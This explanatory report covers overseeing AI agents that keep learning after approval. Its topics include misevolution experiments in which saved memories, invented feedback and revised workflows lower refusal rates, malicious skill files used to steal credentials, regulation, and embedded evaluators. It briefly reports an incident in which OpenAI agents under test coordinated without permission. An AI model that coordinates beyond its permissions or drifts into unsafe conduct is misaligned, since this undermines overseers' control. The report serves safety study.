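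In nine real benchmarks, the reliability of rankings ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems (a model together with its harness), but from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. On a web-browsing test, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also found that evaluators could save money by running fewer tasks on more varied benchmarks. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, but about 14 tasks from each benchmark would have given a reasonably reliable ranking of models for $8,144.

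A published score should also state the conditions of the test. AISI, for example, estimates that in its own set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete 80 per cent of cybersecurity tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if they resemble those in its test. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards record the model, the harness version, the environment and the version of the test data. Larger token budgets make testing more expensive. At GPT-6.2 Sol's price of $2 per million input tokens, an attempt that read 100 million tokens would cost about $200. In a briefing quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

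Evaluators also need to retest when the tools change, and they may not have time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity can cause METR to delay measurements or skip a model. Evaluators can save effort by first checking what has changed. When METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on earlier models, it considered whether there had been important changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. For a network of agents, evaluators should also check for changes in how the agents find and message one another. But a firm may not know when another firm has updated an agent that its own system relies on.

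Because no one can test every future addition, Davidson and colleagues recommend leaving a "safety buffer" by introducing safeguards before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level. A wider buffer is more likely to cover the next improvement, but it would delay useful systems. Evaluators can roughly estimate how wide it should be by trying to improve a model themselves with better prompts and tools, which AISI considers a promising and possibly cheap way to forecast future abilities. Evaluators still don't know how much several additions would improve a model when combined, or whether the gains shrink as models improve.

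## Overseeing systems that acquire skills after release

A safety buffer allows for untested improvements, but approval still depends on the system people use being close to the one evaluators examined. For most products, this is reasonable to assume. An inspector who approves a lift can expect it to have the same motor and brakes next year, and a company that approves a program can record its version and check that nobody has altered it. But an agent that learns can behave differently a month after approval, even if its owner has installed nothing new.

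### Three ways an approval goes out of date

Suppose an insurer tests and approves an AI claims agent in March. By September, the supplier may have trained the model further, the agent may have saved several hundred notes and a few skill files, and another department may have connected it to a repair firm's booking agent. The March tests would not have covered any of these changes.

Changes to the weights are the hardest to inspect directly, but an overseer can ask the supplier to keep a copy of the model from before each update, examine the new training data, and run the same safety tests on both versions. Comparing the results would reveal changes in any behaviour the tests cover.

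An overseer can read memories and skill files directly, compare them with an earlier set and, if the harness keeps good records, trace each one to the case that prompted it. Predicting a file's effect is harder. For example, an agent might note that customers who complain twice usually accept a partial payment. Even if this is true, the note could lead the agent to underpay valid claims.

The overseer can check new tools and partners by examining the list of connections, the permissions for each, and the messages the agents exchange. These records show what the claims agent can access, but not how the repair firm's agent makes decisions.

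### Agents that became less safe as they learned

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they learn, even when no one is attacking them. They looked at changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which a system makes its model calls and combines the results).

In one memory experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B did three rounds of software repairs and saved the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4 per cent of these requests without the saved strategies and 54.4 per cent with them, while the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. With the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases. The strategies, learned from fixing bugs, may have encouraged the agent to treat every request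 as another task to complete. But any long set of coding advice might have a similar effect, so the result doesn't prove that learning from experience was the cause.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included invented records of past actions and the feedback on them. In one case, a medical agent whose records favoured reassurance told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The seven models' responses were unsafe 71.8 per cent of the time on average, but never when the researchers left out the records. The researchers designed the records to teach a bad lesson, so the result shows how easily experience can mislead a model but doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice. GPT-5 was the least affected and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most, although both were leading models at the time.

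The timing of a decline in safety also matters to an overseer. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. Between those rounds, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and had concluded that refunds earn high ratings. But when small models trained themselves on coding problems they had invented, their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

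The workflow experiment shows that a system can become less safe even if none of its parts does. An automatic procedure spent 20 rounds revising a system's workflow to improve its coding scores. The final version generated three independent answers and selected one, often the most detailed. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. If each attempt independently had a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³). We would therefore expect most of the decline from asking three times and preferring any answer to a refusal.

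The researchers tried adding warnings to the prompts, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. The warnings helped, but they did not restore the original level of safety:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategies saved from coding work | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Invented records of past cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
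| Three answers instead of one | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may resist bad lessons better. The calculation for the three-answer workflow would apply to any model that sometimes refuses and sometimes complies.

### Unsafe tools and skill files

A tool that is safe when an agent makes it can also become unsafe when the agent reuses it. In one case that Shao and colleagues describe, an agent wrote a program to remove personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. It later reused the program on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. A reviewer checking the program for use on customer records might have found nothing wrong with it.

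The researchers also tested eight models on 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to make a tool. The second was similar, but security mattered. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time. Some failures came from a faulty tool, and others from using a sound tool without the necessary checks.

Skill files from strangers add the risk of deliberate harm. Jiang and colleagues describe a campaign in which attackers placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace for agents and used them to steal access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser passwords. Li and colleagues counted about two million published skill files for *SkillsBench*. If only those 1,200 were malicious, an agent that loaded 100 files at random would have about a 6 per cent chance of loading at least one of them. The true risk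 could be much higher, because the 1,200 come from a single campaign and attackers try to make their files attractive.

Agents are poor at detecting such files without help. Shao and colleagues hid harmful code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of the samples. When the researchers told it to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69 per cent. This instruction was far more effective than the warnings about memory, but the model still failed to refuse nearly a third of the samples.

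Jiang and colleagues discuss limiting what a skill can do according to how much it is trusted, a safeguard that doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. For example, a firm could let skill files written by its own staff use the payments system, but run downloaded ones in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can't reach money, passwords or the internet. A harmful file that escaped detection would then do less damage.

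### What the law requires when a system changes

The EU AI Act has a rule for "high-risk" systems that keep learning after release. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, however, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The provider must also explain there how the system will continue to comply as it changes.

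Suppose a credit-scoring system updates its weights every month from new repayment records. Its provider could describe these updates at the first assessment, along with the error-rate limits each one must meet. Updates within those limits would not need a new assessment. If the system began to screen job applicants, it would need a new assessment because its intended purpose would have changed.

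This rule works better for a system that improves at one task than for an agent that chooses which skills to learn. A provider can't describe a skill in detail before the agent discovers a need for it, and a description as broad as "any office task" would set no real limit. The Act also doesn't specify whether an agent "continues to learn" if it saves notes but its weights stay fixed. Many agents, including most that do ordinary bookkeeping, would probably not count as high-risk.

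The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable of posing such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's ability to learn new, distinct tasks, its autonomy and the tools it has access to. The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model's ability to learn new skills can therefore help bring it under these rules, although Annex XIII sets no threshold for that ability.

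The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

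In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices seek authorisation in advance for later changes, through a "predetermined change control plan". Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

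For example, the maker of software that finds tumours in lung scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 92 per cent of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. If a version found only 90 per cent, the maker could not release it under the plan.

The two schemes differ mainly in who agrees to the limits. The FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas the EU Act lets providers of most high-risk systems outside product-safety law assess their own systems. The FDA also expects a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Neither scheme fits an agent that might learn almost anything. A regulator could adapt them by approving a procedure for adding skills instead of a list of skills, for example by specifying the tests that every new skill must pass and the actions that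 remain forbidden whatever the agent learns.

### Safeguards for networks of agents

Rules for individual products are less useful when an ability belongs to a network of agents, because there may be no single provider responsible for it. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands" and propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents deal with one another, basic safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation.

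Under the market rules, agents would work in an environment insulated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. They would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check their payments, code and messages before these affected anything outside. In the earlier example of the forged letter, someone would have had a chance to notice the new bank account before the money left. The market would also keep records for auditors and track each agent's reputation, so that unreliable agents lost business. However, a bad reputation is a weak deterrent if an agent's owner can relaunch it under another name.

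Monitors would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also look for groups forming stable, heavily used connections, because these groups could become lasting "intelligence cores". Tomašev and colleagues think general capability might arrive gradually, so monitors would need to follow trends as well as watch for a threshold.

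They argue that several layers can be robust if they mostly fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four layers misses one harmful action in ten. If the failures are independent, all four layers miss one harmful action in 10,000. If two layers always fail together, perhaps because the monitor runs on the same model as the agents and has the same blind spots, all four miss one in 1,000.

Companies use agents partly to avoid having a person check every action, so they would have a strong incentive to weaken the proposed insulation. It can also be hard to maintain, as in the July 2026 incident, when OpenAI agents under test coordinated without permission.

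### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can watch a model develop during training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Such an evaluator could follow a system as it changes instead of examining one version. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

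Anthropic moved first, announcing in October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Another evaluator, SecureBio, has less access and needs approval to publish.

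Two METR reports from November show what outsiders with access can achieve. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the work as separate from the September pledge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's conclusions. In a reply in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted this drawback but argued that publishing the details would have helped other developers go faster.

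OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

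Critics replied that this fell short of the pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that they don't have employee-level access. He also quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let it publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

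Even full access would leave part of the problem unsolved. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, and Anthropic excludes customer data. These evaluators can therefore learn more about changes to a model's weights than about the notes and skill files that agents accumulate at customers' firms. The firms would have to inspect those notes and files themselves.

### Whether readable skills are easier to audit

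Firms could oversee their agents more easily if the agents learned only by saving notes in files, because deleting a bad note is more reliable than trying to undo bad training. In the customer service simulation, an overseer could have deleted the lesson about refunds and tested the agent again.

The experiments by Shao and colleagues support this view. Deleting the coding agent's saved strategies would return it to refusing 99.4 per cent of harmful requests, because its weights never changed. For a small model that had become less safe by training itself, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below the original level. A developer can restore an older copy of the weights, but that also removes every useful skill the model has learned since. If the skills are stored in files, the developer can remove one and keep the rest.

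However, a reviewer may read a file without recognising its effects. The three-answer workflow and the program for removing personal details both looked harmless. There may also be too much to read. If 200 agents each save five notes a day, and each note takes two minutes to check, one day's notes take more than 33 hours. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes this difficulty in the investigation of the July incident. The outside researchers had only six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, reported that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

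Readable skills would help with oversight in practice only if the harness recorded where every file came from, kept old versions and prevented the agent from altering these records. New files would start with few permissions. Because files can interact, a new file would take effect only after the agent had passed safety tests with its whole collection loaded. People could then focus their review on files that affect money, private data or the agent's own permissions.

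The tests would have to be large enough to detect a small decline in safety. If an agent's rate of unsafe responses rose from zero to 2 per cent, a test of ten questions would miss the change 82 per cent of the time, and a test of 150 would miss it about 5 per cent. The firm would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, because a new model might respond differently to the same files.

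This design works only while the weights stay fixed. If the supplier later trained the model on the agent's experience, the files would no longer contain everything the agent had learned, and deleting a file might not remove the skill.
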